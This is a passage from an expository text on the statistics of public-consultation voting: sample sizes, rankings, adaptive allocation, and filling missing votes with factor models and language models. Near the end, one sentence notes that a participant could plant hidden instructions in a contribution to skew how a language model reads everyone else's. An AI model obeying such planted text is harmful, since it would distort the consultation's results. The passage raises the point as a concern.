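Suppose n randomly chosen people answer a statement. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the recorded approval rate is off by e or more:

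- P(error of at least e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²)

With m statements, the chance that at least one rate is off by that much is at most m times as large. This step is known as a union bound. If the organisers accept a failure probability of d, they can set 2m × exp(−2ne²) equal to d and solve for n:

- n = ln(2m/d) / (2e²)

For 275 statements and d = 0.05, the numerator is ln(11,000), or 9.31.

| Margin e | Votes per statement | Participants with 34 votes each |
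| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1,861 | 15,000 |
| 0.10 | 466 | 3,800 |
| 0.18 | 139 | 1,100 |

The last row corresponds to the 2023 exercise, which averaged at most 139 votes per statement.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed, while cutting the failure probability from 5% to 1% adds only 17%. With ten times as many statements in the pool, each statement needs 25% more votes, so the number of participants needed rises from 15,000 to 188,000.

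The votes on any one statement must come from independently drawn people. The union bound doesn't require votes on different statements to be independent, so it still holds even though each participant votes on 34 statements.

### Why fewer votes may be enough

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any approval rate, so it has to allow for a rate of 50%, where samples vary most. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.1275 at 85%. The normal approximation takes this into account:

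- n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.96 for a single 95% interval and 3.74 for 275 intervals that must all be right together with 95% probability.

| Method | Votes for e = 0.05 | Votes for e = 0.10 | Margin with 139 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, all 275 statements | 1,861 | 466 | 0.18 |
| Normal, all 275, approval near 50% | 1,401 | 350 | 0.16 |
| Normal, all 275, approval near 85% | 715 | 179 | 0.11 |
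| Normal, one statement, approval near 85% | 196 | 49 | 0.06 |

Under the normal approximation, a five-point margin at 85% approval requires about 5,800 participants instead of 15,000. The approximation is less reliable for small samples and approval rates close to 100%, so 715 votes is a realistic figure and 1,861 is a safe one.

The last row is right for someone looking up one particular principle. But with separate 95% intervals, about 14 of the 275 intervals would miss the true rate, and a ranking favors statements that scored above their true rate by chance. If 100 statements all had a true rate of 80% and each got 139 votes, the highest observed rate would typically be 88% or 89%. Anyone who selects statements for their high scores therefore needs intervals that hold for the whole pool at once.

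### Finding a winner or a generally acceptable list

Some goals don't require an accurate rate for every statement. In *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015) ask how many ballots one must sample to find the option that would win if everyone's ballot counted. They assume a margin of victory of at least ε, meaning that at least a share ε of all ballots would have to change before the winner lost. Under approval voting, the winner then leads every rival by at least ε, so estimating each approval rate within ε/2 is enough. For a lead of ten percentage points in a pool of 275 statements, the formula above again gives 1,861 ballots.

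On these complete ballots, each voter judges all 275 statements. If each voter judges only 34, the organisers need about eight times as many voters, which brings the number back to 15,000.

The number of ballots needed grows with the logarithm of the pool size but doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so a country needs no larger a sample than a town. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that no method can avoid this growth for approval or Borda. Under plurality voting, where each person names one favourite, the number doesn't depend on the pool size either. A platform with sparse votes can't use plurality to reduce the number of ballots, because its participants don't read the whole pool.

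Organisers don't know the winner's lead in advance. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) shows that they can estimate it from a sample whose size again doesn't depend on the number of voters. However, the error grows in proportion to the electorate, so such a sample cannot confirm a victory by a few votes.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, samples issues as well as people. Each observation is one person's opinion on one issue, with important issues drawn more often. For yes/no issues, a collective decision's score is the share of sampled opinions it matches. Qiu proves how many observations are enough to bring this score close to its value in the whole population for every permitted decision at once. The number grows with the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of permitted decisions is. The VC dimension is the largest number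 of issues on which that set contains every possible combination of answers.

If the organisers can accept or reject each of 275 statements freely, the VC dimension is 275. Qiu's bound contains an unspecified constant, but for a finite pool we can get a number by applying Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound to all 2^275 possible lists:

- ln(2 × 2^275 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 38,900 votes in total

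That is about 141 votes per statement, close to the number in the 2023 exercise. The total is less than a tenth of the 512,000 votes needed to bring every approval rate within five points, because errors on individual statements largely cancel out in the average. Accepting every statement that gets a majority in the sample then gives a list whose average match with people's opinions is at most ten points below the best possible. The list may still be wrong about particular statements, mostly ones that divide people almost evenly.

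The narrower choice between eight finished drafts of a constitution needs fewer votes. The same calculation gives 1,154 in total, however many statements the drafts cover. Both figures assume that each vote comes from a new random draw of a person and a statement. Thirty-four votes from one person carry less information than 34 such draws if that person's opinions are related. If every statement had equal weight, near-duplicates would again count several times.

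### A full order and a top set

The number of votes needed to tell two statements apart depends on the gap g between their approval rates. If we treat the votes on them as independent, the 95% margin on the difference shrinks to the size of the gap when each statement has:

- n = 2 × 1.96² × p(1 − p) / g² votes

With that many votes, the sample puts the two in the right order about 97.5% of the time. For approval rates near 85%, n is close to 1/g².

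| Gap | Votes on each statement |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 98 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |
| 0.3 points (85.0% against 85.3%) | 109,000 |

In a pool of 275, a gap of 0.3 percentage points between neighbours is normal. The rates all lie between 0% and 100%, so the 274 gaps cannot average more than about 0.36 points. If the rates are spread evenly from 10% to 95%, each gap is 0.31 points.

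Giving each statement 109,000 votes would take about 880,000 participants casting 34 votes each. Even then, the full order wouldn't be reliable, because the real gaps between statements' rates are uneven. If the 275 rates fell at random between 10% and 95%, the smallest gap would typically be about 0.001 percentage points. Ordering those two statements reliably would take nearly eight billion votes on each.

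Identifying a top set, such as the top ten, depends only on the gap in approval at the cut-off. Suppose the tenth statement has 88% approval and the eleventh 83%. About 400 votes on each are enough to put these two in the right order. Guarding against any statement in the pool landing on the wrong side of the cut-off takes about 2,900 votes on each. The top ten can be identified even if the order within it remains unknown.

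The advantage disappears if the organisers insist on exactly ten statements and the tenth and eleventh are 0.3 points apart. They can avoid this by letting the list's length vary and placing the cut-off in a wide gap, but they should state the permitted range of lengths before seeing the votes. Otherwise they could choose a cut-off that includes a statement they favour.

### Tiers and rank intervals

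Organisers can show how much of a published order the votes support by giving each statement a range of possible ranks. A statement's best possible rank is one more than the number of statements whose score intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of statements minus the number whose score intervals lie entirely below its own.

The six statements below have 400 votes each. Their approval intervals use z = 2.64, so there is about a 95% probability that all six contain the true approval rates.

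| Recorded approval | Interval | Possible ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 93–99% | 1–2 |
| 91% | 87–95% | 1–4 |
| 88% | 84–92% | 2–4 |
| 86% | 81–91% | 2–4 |
| 74% | 68–80% | 5–6 |
| 71% | 65–77% | 5–6 |

The votes clearly separate the first four statements from the last two, so the organisers could publish two tiers and list the statements in each alphabetically. A numbered list from one to six would imply a more precise order than the organisers know.

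Rank intervals can be very wide in a large pool. Suppose again that 275 approval rates are spread evenly from 10% to 95% and that each statement has 139 votes. A statement with 85% approval would rank 33rd, but its possible ranks would run from 1st to about 120th. These intervals are wider than necessary because the method compares separate margins of error instead of testing each difference directly. More refined methods can narrow them. For votes that compare statements, *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops sets of possible ranks whose guarantee doesn't rely on a large sample. It covers the case where each participant picks a favourite from a small subset and the choices follow a Plackett–Luce model.

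### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Pairwise comparisons must first link the whole pool. If the pairs are random, this takes roughly (m/2) × ln(m) comparisons for m statements, or about 770 for 275 statements. Twenty-three people could supply that many with 34 answers each, but the resulting ranking would be very poor.

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) proves that accurate strengths don't require many more. The number only has to grow slightly faster than m × ln(m). The method uses a random walk from statement to statement. Each step picks an opponent of the current statement, and the walk is more likely to move there the more often that opponent won. A statement's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. For the three statements with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the shares approach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

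As with the bounds for representative sets, only this bound's growth rate is useful in practice. If the strongest statement is ten times as strong as the weakest, the sufficient condition for a 10% relative error is about 29 billion comparisons per statement, because it contains the fifth power of that ratio.

The analysis also shows that the pattern of comparisons matters. The spectral gap measures how well connected the comparison graph is, and the number of comparisons in the bound grows with the inverse square of this gap. Suppose a platform compares the first week's statements with one another a million times and does the same for the second week's, but only 25 comparisons link the two weeks. Even if those 25 pairs are evenly matched, the relative level of the two weeks' statements remains uncertain, and another million comparisons within each week wouldn't change that. A pair of statements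 from different weeks that looks even could have a true win rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) extends the theory to people who rank several statements at once. The total number of times the platform shows any statement to anyone must grow at least in proportion to m. If the platform draws statements at random, growth in proportion to m × ln(m) is enough, so random assignment is close to the best possible design.

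Their lower bound on the error also shows how much a longer ranking helps. The next table applies this bound to statements of equal strength, with very long rankings as the baseline.

| Statements in each ranking | Displays needed for the same precision |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.0 times as many |
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 34 | 1.1 |

Ranking five statements gives more than twice as much information per statement displayed as comparing pairs. Short rankings provide most of the benefit, so there is little reason to ask people to rank 34 statements, which few would do carefully.

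In All Our Ideas' New York consultation, each idea appeared in an average of 198 comparisons. The same bound roughly implies that, at best, if two ideas looked evenly matched, the true rate at which one beat the other could have been anywhere between 40% and 60%.

For a top set, Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the plainest method, which counts each statement's wins. They define a statement's score as its chance of beating a randomly chosen statement, and Δ as the gap in scores at the cut-off. With N comparisons per statement:

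- if Δ is at least 4 × √(ln m / N), counting wins finds the exact top set with probability of at least 1 − 1/m²
- if Δ is at most (1/7) × √(ln m / N), every method fails at least one time in seven for some populations

For 275 statements and a gap of five points, about 36,000 comparisons per statement are certainly enough, and 46 are too few in the worst case. Both numbers are proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap, so no method can avoid this dependence.

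A full order has to meet the condition at every neighbouring pair. Even if the 275 scores were equally spaced, the gaps would be only 1/275, or 0.36 points. Meeting the condition for a full order therefore takes at least 190 times as many comparisons as meeting it for a top set with a five-point gap.

Tolerating a few mistakes reduces the number of comparisons almost as much. If up to h members of the top set may be wrong, Shah and Wainwright show that Δ can be the gap in score between the statement h places above the last accepted one and the statement h places below the first rejected one. For a top ten with two permitted errors, Δ is the gap between the 8th and 13th statements. If the scores are evenly spaced, this is five times the gap between the 10th and 11th, and the number of comparisons falls by a factor of 25. The two errors would also tend to involve statements close to the cutoff,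 so few participants would mind them.

These results on counting wins don't assume a Bradley–Terry model. In a simulation with 500 items and two groups with opposite preferences, counting found the top 125 correctly in all 50 trials, while a more elaborate method based on that model often failed. But the target was the Borda order, so the simulation doesn't show that a single top set is a good answer for a divided public.

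Negahban and colleagues found the opposite weakness in simulations with 400 items, where they compared a limited set of random pairs repeatedly. Ranking by the share of comparisons won kept making errors however many times they repeated each pair, while Rank Centrality's errors shrank. The two findings are consistent because counting wins treats all opponents as equally strong, which is fair when every statement faces a similar mix of opponents. When the mix differs, a model can correct for it if the model is roughly right. An organiser who controls which comparisons voters see can therefore spread them evenly and count wins, which is simpler and needs fewer assumptions than fitting a model.

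### Sending votes where they matter

Collecting the same number of votes on every statement wastes votes if the goal is to find a top set or every statement above a fixed bar. If the bar is 80%, a statement with 30% approval can be ruled out without measuring its approval to within a five-point margin of error.

Suppose the organisers check the results three times and, at each check, stop showing any statement whose whole interval lies on one side of the bar. They must divide the 5% failure probability among the three checks, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to produce a wrong result. The formula becomes ln(2m × 3/d) / (2e²). The table shows one possible outcome for 275 statements.

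| Check | Margin | Votes per statement by then | Statements settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 15 points | 232 | 200 |
| Second | 7 points | 1,062 | 50 |
| Third | 4 points | 3,252 | 20 |

The total is about 181,000 votes, or 5,300 participants with 34 votes each. Five statements remain undecided, and the organisers could publish them as undecided. Giving all 275 statements a four-point margin in a single round would take 800,000 votes and 23,500 participants. The saving in a real consultation depends on how many statements lie close to its bar.

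Choosing a top ten works the same way but without a fixed bar. A statement makes the top ten once its interval lies above the intervals of all but nine others, and is ruled out once ten others have intervals above its own.

Savings can be larger if opinions have a simple structure. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) cites a result by Jamieson and Nowak that if the m items lie in a hidden space of d dimensions, the number of well-chosen comparisons needed grows with d × log²(m). For small d, this grows far more slowly than the m × ln(m) needed with random pairs. But a platform cannot know beforehand whether a two-dimensional map describes its statements well, and if it doesn't, the platform may choose the wrong comparisons.

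Adaptive data are also less reusable. If the organisers later lower the bar from 80% to 60%, they will find few votes on the statements near 60%. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, choose questions to learn as much as possible about each respondent's general outlook. These questions tend to divide people, so they may not include a popular statement near the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that data collected for one model may lose their advantage over randomly collected data when used with another model.

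A compromise is to reserve part of each ballot for random statements. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting two procedures each fill part of a participant's list, or dividing the participants between them. If ten of each person's 34 answers were on random statements, each of 275 statements would get about 36 such votes per thousand participants. These votes could be used to check the adaptive results and to begin analyses that nobody had planned.

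### Errors that more votes do not remove

All these formulas assume that the people who answer a statement are a random sample of the public whose opinion the organisers want. Suppose 30% of the public follows AI news and 90% of those people approve a statement, compared with 70% of everyone else. The true approval rate is 76%. If 80% of the recruited sample follows AI news, the expected rate is 86%. With 10,000 votes, the 95% interval is 86% plus or minus 0.7 points, which excludes the true rate. A random sample of 70 people would have a margin of ten points, but its estimate would on average equal the true rate. Reweighting would correct the recruitment bias only if the organisers had recorded who follows AI news.

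Routing causes the same problem when people's chance of seeing a statement depends on their opinions. In the earlier example with two opinion groups, the raw approval rate was 74% instead of 50%, and it would stay near 74% even with a million votes if the platform kept showing the statement mostly to one group. Here too, reweighting needs a record of the routing, and it fails for statements that some people had no chance of seeing.

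Adaptive allocation can also prolong the effect of an unlucky start, as Polis's lottery does. If a platform stops showing any statement that has fewer than six agreements after ten votes, a statement with 80% true approval has a 3.3% chance of being dropped. In a pool with 100 such statements, about three would disappear, and adding participants wouldn't bring them back. Using wide intervals at the first check prevents most of these losses, and occasionally showing dropped statements at random gives them a way to return.

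Statements submitted late get fewer votes than early ones. In a consultation with 15,000 participants, a statement submitted after 95% of them have finished can be shown only to the remaining 750. If the platform treats all 275 statements alike, the late one will get about 93 votes, which leaves a Hoeffding margin of 22 points. Showing it to all 750 people would reduce the margin to eight points, compared with five for the early statements. Those 750 people may also differ from earlier visitors, for instance because a campaign brought them to the site. Organisers who don't want an early submission deadline can hold a separate round in which a fresh random sample votes on the late statements and some of the early ones.

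## Filling in missing votes, and tests on hidden answers

Organisers who cannot collect more votes can estimate the missing ones, which statisticians call imputation. Grossi points out that any fair summary of an incomplete vote matrix has to estimate either the individual missing votes or the collective figures that depend on them. A method can estimate one well and the other badly.

### Four ways to fill a cell

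We code the votes of the five people from the first example as 1 for agreement, 0 for a pass and −1 for disagreement. Mira disagreed with A, the rule against medical advice, and we hide that vote.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Jonas | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Kofi | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lena | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mira | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

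The statement average is the simplest estimate, and Polis uses it when sorting participants into groups. The other four votes on A average 0.5, so this method wrongly predicts that Mira leans towards agreeing.

A nearest-neighbour method predicts Mira's vote on A by copying the vote of the person who voted most like her. Adding up the differences on B, C, D and E puts Mira at a distance of 1 from Lena, 2 from Ines and Kofi, and 4 from Jonas. Lena disagreed with A, so the method correctly predicts −1. With more data, one would average the votes of several neighbours, but in a sparse matrix two people may have voted on only a handful of the same statements, which makes the choice of neighbour close to arbitrary.

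Matrix factorisation uses all the votes at once. It gives each person and each statement a position on one or more hidden scales, and in its simplest form predicts:

- vote = the statement's own level + the person's position × the statement's position

A computer chooses the numbers that best reproduce the recorded votes, then applies the formula to the empty cells. In this matrix, Mira is near Lena and far from Kofi based on the votes on D, and the best one-scale fit predicts about 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.9 for her vote on A. A model with 13 free numbers fitted to 24 votes is fragile, so real applications add a penalty for extreme values.

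A language model can make the prediction from text. One could give it the wording of A along with Mira's other votes or something she wrote, such as "My village has no doctor, so people will ask the chatbot." From her writing, it could guess that she opposes A even if she had cast no votes. The three other methods need votes on A from somebody, whereas a language model can also guess votes on a new statement that nobody has voted on yet.

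If we restore Mira's vote and hide Jonas's disagreement with C instead, the average is 1, because everyone else agreed with C. His nearest neighbour is Ines, who voted the same way as he did on the other four statements and agreed with C. The factor model also predicts 1. All three predictions are wrong, and using any of them would raise C from four agreements to five, level with B. These methods rely on finding people who resemble each other, so they tend to erase an opinion that nobody else shares.

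### Predicted votes on Remesh

On Remesh, the commercial platform that ranks statements by their lowest approval in any group, participants answer an open question in their own words, vote on some of the other answers and choose between pairs of them. The software predicts the remaining agreement votes, then calculates the share of each demographic group that agrees with each answer.

In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) describe STUMP, a model for this task that combines a language model with a factor model so that what it learns from one sample, topic or language can help with another. They measure its data efficiency as NK/n, where N is the number of people, K the number of statements and n the number of votes collected. If 1,000 people each cast 28 votes, the efficiency is about 7 with 200 statements and about 71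 with 2,000. They report that the number of votes needed per person stays constant as the numbers of people and statements grow.

This is compatible with the proofs about representative sets, where a fixed questionnaire needs at least the square of the pool size, because those proofs allow for any pattern of opinion, while a hybrid model relies on similar people voting alike and similar texts getting similar votes. The efficiency ratio also counts only how many cells each vote has to support, so it would be just as high for a model that filled them at random.

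Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used Remesh's predictions to draft guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. A screenshot of their results shows eleven answers to a question about disputed vaccine information, each with an estimated 55% agreement among 273 people. The answers range from relying heavily on official health bodies to avoiding the topic altogether. Across every age, religion and sex category shown, the estimates lie between 46% and 63%. Opinion may have been that even, but a model that pulls answers with few ratings towards the average would also produce estimates this close together.

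In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) looked for objectives for how a chatbot should respond to questions about mental health. About 300 Americans submitted more than 1,000 statements, and around ten people voted on each. Roughly 3% of the cells in the matrix therefore held a real vote, and the model filled in the other 97%. The team then kept the statements whose estimated agreement was above about 50% in every group, with groups defined by age, ethnicity, party, income and other traits.

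Hispanic participants made up 6% of the project's participants. If Remesh had assigned statements at random, more than half would have had no real vote from any Hispanic participant (0.94¹⁰ = 54%). The group's estimated agreement with those statements would have depended entirely on how other people voted and on the model's assumptions about Hispanic participants' views. Because the score uses the lowest group, one such estimate can determine a statement's score.

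Taking the lowest of many noisy estimates also biases the result downwards. If a statement has 58% support in each of 20 groups, and each estimate has an independent standard error of five percentage points, the lowest estimate will be about 49% on average. The result can instead be too high if the model smooths away a group's real opposition.

GPT-4 turned the surviving statements into objectives, seven mental-health experts revised them, and, as a safeguard, about 300 members of the public voted directly on the results. Each objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group. The final sets had 96% to 98% support. Because these were real votes, a statement that the model wrongly rated highly could do little harm. But statements that it wrongly rated low never reached the vote, and the final support figures don't show how many there were.

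### A ranking that leaves the cells empty

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They worried that a statement might drop out because the model predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup would dislike it. So they also accepted statements that did well on a second measure from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that shows readers' corrections beneath posts.

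The Community Notes algorithm fits a factor model to the recorded votes:

- vote of person p on statement s ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is how readily this person agrees with things, and f_p and f_s are the person's and the statement's positions on the main line of division. The algorithm ranks statements by their intercept, i_s, which is the support left over after the model has accounted for which side people are on. The same formula could predict any person's vote on any statement, but the ranking doesn't need those predictions.

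In the earlier example with two opinion groups, the statement had 80% support in one group and 20% in the other, but its raw approval rate was 74% instead of 50% because the platform showed it mostly to the first group. On the 1 and −1 scale, the groups' average votes are 0.6 and −0.6. If the groups sit at positions 1 and −1 and we leave out the general and personal terms, the intercept must be 0 and the statement's position 0.6. In the model, the statement therefore splits people along the usual line and has no support beyond that, no matter how unevenly the platform showed it to the two groups.

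However, the intercept can differ widely from the approval rate. If the first group really did make up 90% of the public, true approval would be 74%, but the intercept would still be 0. The intercept therefore suits organisers looking for common ground between two sides, but would mislead anyone who wants to know what most people think. A penalty in the fit also pulls the intercepts of statements with few votes towards zero, which again puts statements added late at a disadvantage.

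In the peacebuilding project, the two measures together only produced a shortlist. A language model condensed the shortlist into collective statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted on them. Every published statement had at least 84% support on each side.

### Approval predicted from people's own words

Some methods collect no votes on the statements. In generative social choice, a language model reads what each participant has written, drafts new statements and estimates how much each participant would like them. *Generative Social Choice*, by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, does this with GPT-4o and builds a list of statements of limited total length. The model tries to draft a statement with as many supporters as possible in a given group. Estimating approval is equivalent to filling in a missing vote, since it assigns a participant a level of approval for a text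 they have never seen.

They prove a version of justified representation that allows for mistakes. If the predictions are exact but the drafted statements have only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be protected as it would with perfect drafting. If the predictions are wrong as well, a group may also get statements that its members like somewhat less than the guarantee would otherwise require, and the loss grows with the size of the errors.

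The proof assumes a limit on the prediction error for every participant and every statement, but an accuracy test normally gives only the average error. If a model is off by half a level for most people and by three levels for a few, its average error is small, yet the guarantee has to allow for an error of three levels. Those few are quite likely to be the people a representative list is supposed to protect.

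In the paper's experiments with drug reviews and with text from a Polis consultation about improving a city, the method beat four simpler ones on satisfaction and proportionality. It suits cases where participants have written a lot but voted little. For a pool of 200 finished principles, asking people to vote seems more direct.

### How to test a prediction

Predictions of missing votes can't be checked directly because there are no real votes to compare them with. The standard test is therefore to hide some of the votes people did cast, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the real votes. The conclusions this test can support depend on which votes are hidden.

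| What the test hides | The situation it imitates |
| --- | --- |
| Random cells in each row | a participant stopped before reaching some statements |
| One statement, for part of the participants | later participants never saw a statement that earlier ones judged |
| All the votes of some participants | people never took part |

The score also needs a baseline. In the 18 Polis datasets that Lindeboom and colleagues examined, a program that always predicted agreement would be right 67% of the time, excluding passes.

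Zhang and colleagues ran the first two kinds of test on a 2016 American election survey with 64,600 respondents and 38 questions about politics. They used half of the respondents to learn the questions' positions on four hidden scales. For the other half, they revealed a few answers per person and predicted the hidden ones. Using two scales gave larger errors, and using eight gave no improvement over four.

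Their main interest was which questions to ask first. They start with a variance for each hidden scale, which measures the uncertainty about a person's position on it, and pick the question that most reduces the total variance. Suppose there are two scales, each with a variance of 1. A question with a weight of 2 on the first scale reduces its variance to 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. A second question like it would reduce the total by only 0.09 more, while a question with a weight of 1.5 on the second scale would reduce it by 0.69, so they ask that one next. This calculation doesn't use the answers, so everyone gets the same questions in the same order. A second version of the model treats answers as categories instead of points on a continuous scale, and in that version the next question does depend on earlier answers.

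In the 2016 survey, the first question was whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health-care law. Then came questions on abortion, the environment and immigration. Five questions chosen this way predicted the hidden answers about as well as ten random ones. The advantage over random questions disappeared once people had answered two-thirds of the survey, and it was minimal throughout for questions about crime and the economy.

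Some questions remained hard to predict even when the model was given all of a person's other answers. The average error on these questions was close to 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, about the same as flipping a coin on a yes/no question. Zhang and colleagues advise asking such questions directly if the answers matter. Yet the model's errors largely cancelled out across people. The average prediction for a question was never more than 0.1 from the average answer, and on all but two questions it was within 0.05. For a yes/no question, 0.1 on this scale corresponds to five percentage points of support.

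So a model can estimate the total fairly well even if it is nearly useless for guessing what one person thinks. But this model was trained on data from more than 30,000 people who had answered almost every question. A voting platform has no such data to train on, only the same sparse votes that need filling in.

### The Brazilian test of language models

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) applied the third kind of test to language models. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from demographic details alone.

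The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of the individual choices correctly, and three others predicted about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were more accurate than a simple rule that people always choose their own candidate's proposals in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same programme, so the rule didn't apply, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

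For the collective result, Gudiño and colleagues compared each proposal's win rate in a small sample with its rate among all 267 volunteers. They measured the match with R², which is 100% when one set of rates rises exactly in line with the other. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, gave an R² of roughly 30%. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

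| | Individual answers | Collective totals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, US survey | on some questions, hardly better than a coin flip | average answer within 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Gudiño and colleagues, Brazil | about 70% to 77% of choices right | R² up from about 30% to 75% with a 5% sample |

The jump from 30% to 75% is impressive, but the starting point was very low. Thirteen people's choices cover each proposal only about 13 times, so the raw win rates are mostly noise. The study compared the language models with those raw rates rather than with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same choices, so we don't know how much of the gain needed a language model. R² also ignores the level and spread of the rates. It would still be 100% if the predictions moved every win rate halfway towards 50%. That would keep the proposals in the same order but move some of them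 across a fixed cut-off.

All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's choices more accurately than those of people without a college education, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Some models' answers also depended on which proposal came first in the question. In some cases, they picked the same proposal in both orders less than 70% of the time.

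All the models in this test date from 2024 or before, so the accuracy figures may not hold for newer ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes the Brazilian study as its first chapter, with the same models and figures, so it should not count as a second confirmation. A later chapter deals with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in ordinary-looking text. This is a concern wherever a model infers votes from people's words, since a participant could write a contribution designed to change how the model reads everyone else's.

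Gudiño and colleagues also had the model predict new choices for volunteers whose other choices it knew. The collective result improved more than with demographic details alone, and they suggest this is because a person's own choices are more informative. That is encouraging for voting platforms, where most participants cast at least some votes.

### How accurate predictions can reverse an order

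Suppose 1,000 people hold opinions on two statements, X and Y, and 100 of them belong to a minority. In the majority, 90% agree with X, compared with 10% in the minority. In both groups, 84% agree with Y. Overall, X has 82% support and Y has 84%, so Y should rank first.

In this simplified example, one model predicts all 2,000 votes. Its only errors are in the minority's votes on X, which it predicts will match everyone else's, giving 90 agreements instead of 10. A second, less accurate model makes 160 mistakes on each statement, half of them false agreements and half false disagreements.

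| | Individual votes right | X | Y | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True opinions | – | 82% | 84% | Y |
| Model that misreads the minority | 96% | 90% | 84% | X |
| Model with balanced errors | 84% | 82% | 84% | Y |

The model with 96% accuracy reverses the order, while the one with 84% accuracy gets both totals exactly right. The errors in bridging scores are even larger. The lowest approval of X in either group is 10%, but the first model predicts 90%. An organiser using that model would publish X as common ground even though nine in ten members of the minority reject it.

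A hidden-answer test would reveal the problem only if testers broke down the results. The first model is right 20% of the time for the minority on statement X. The Brazilian results suggest that such clustering is realistic, although the gaps there were smaller. Testers should report errors by group and by statement, and whether the errors lean in one direction.

A test can also hide only the votes of people who chose to answer. In the earlier example, 20 people who disagreed closed the page in irritation, so the test has only the other 80 votes to hide. A model that passes it perfectly will still estimate that about 75% of people like the statement, and it will fill in roughly 15 agreements and 5 disagreements for the 20 who left, all of whom disagreed.

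Frequent voters also dominate the test if its cells are picked at random. In Gelauff's Polis data, each of the most active tenth would supply at least about five times as many test cells as the median participant. Their votes are also the easiest to predict, because the model has more of them to learn from. Calculating accuracy person by person, and separately for people with few votes, gives a figure less skewed by frequent voters.

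Even correct predictions can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose 8 of 10 people agree with a statement, and a program fills in the average for another 290. The matrix now shows 240 agreements out of 300, and the lower end of the Wilson interval rises from 0.49 to 0.75, although no one has cast another vote. Better methods do add some information, but a filled cell always carries less than a real vote, and software that receives only the finished matrix cannot distinguish the two.

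### Four repairs

Multiple imputation deals with this false confidence. Instead of filling the matrix once, the analyst fills it several times with random draws from the model's range of plausible votes and repeats the whole analysis for each version. Zhang and colleagues mention it as a common approach in survey research. With M versions, the usual formula for the combined variance is:

- total variance = average variance within a version + (1 + 1/M) × variance between versions

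Suppose a statement's approval is 78%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 86% in five filled matrices of 300 people. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points (a variance of 4.9). The variance between the five is 10, so the total variance is 4.9 + 1.2 × 10 = 16.9 and the correct standard error is 4.1 points. Filled matrices can also show how stable a ranking is. A principle that makes the top ten in only 12 of 20 matrices does not have a secure place there. But if the model mispredicts a minority's votes, it will do so in every matrix, and the interval will not account for this bias.

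Weighting corrects for uneven exposure without filling in missing votes. Each vote is given a weight of 1 divided by the chance that the platform would show that statement to that person. In the two-group example, that chance was 90% for the first group and 10% for the second, so each vote from the first group counts 1.11 times and each vote from the second counts 10 times. This gives the correct approval rate of 50%, the same as weighting the two groups' approval rates equally.

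Weighting by exposure reduces precision, so the 100 votes in the example are only about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. The platform has to record the chance of selection each time it picks a statement, which Polis does not do. The weighting also does not correct for people who left because they disliked a statement.

A third repair checks the predictions against a random sample of real votes. The analyst takes the average prediction for everyone and adds the average error in the sample:

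- estimate = average prediction for all participants + average of (real vote − predicted vote) in the sample

This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, the subject of a 2023 *Science* article cited in *CrowdLLM*, a paper on simulated populations. For example, the first model predicted 90% support for statement X. If 200 randomly chosen people vote on it, about 82% will agree, and the predictions for them will average about 90%. The correction is then about −8 points, which brings the estimate back to about 82%.

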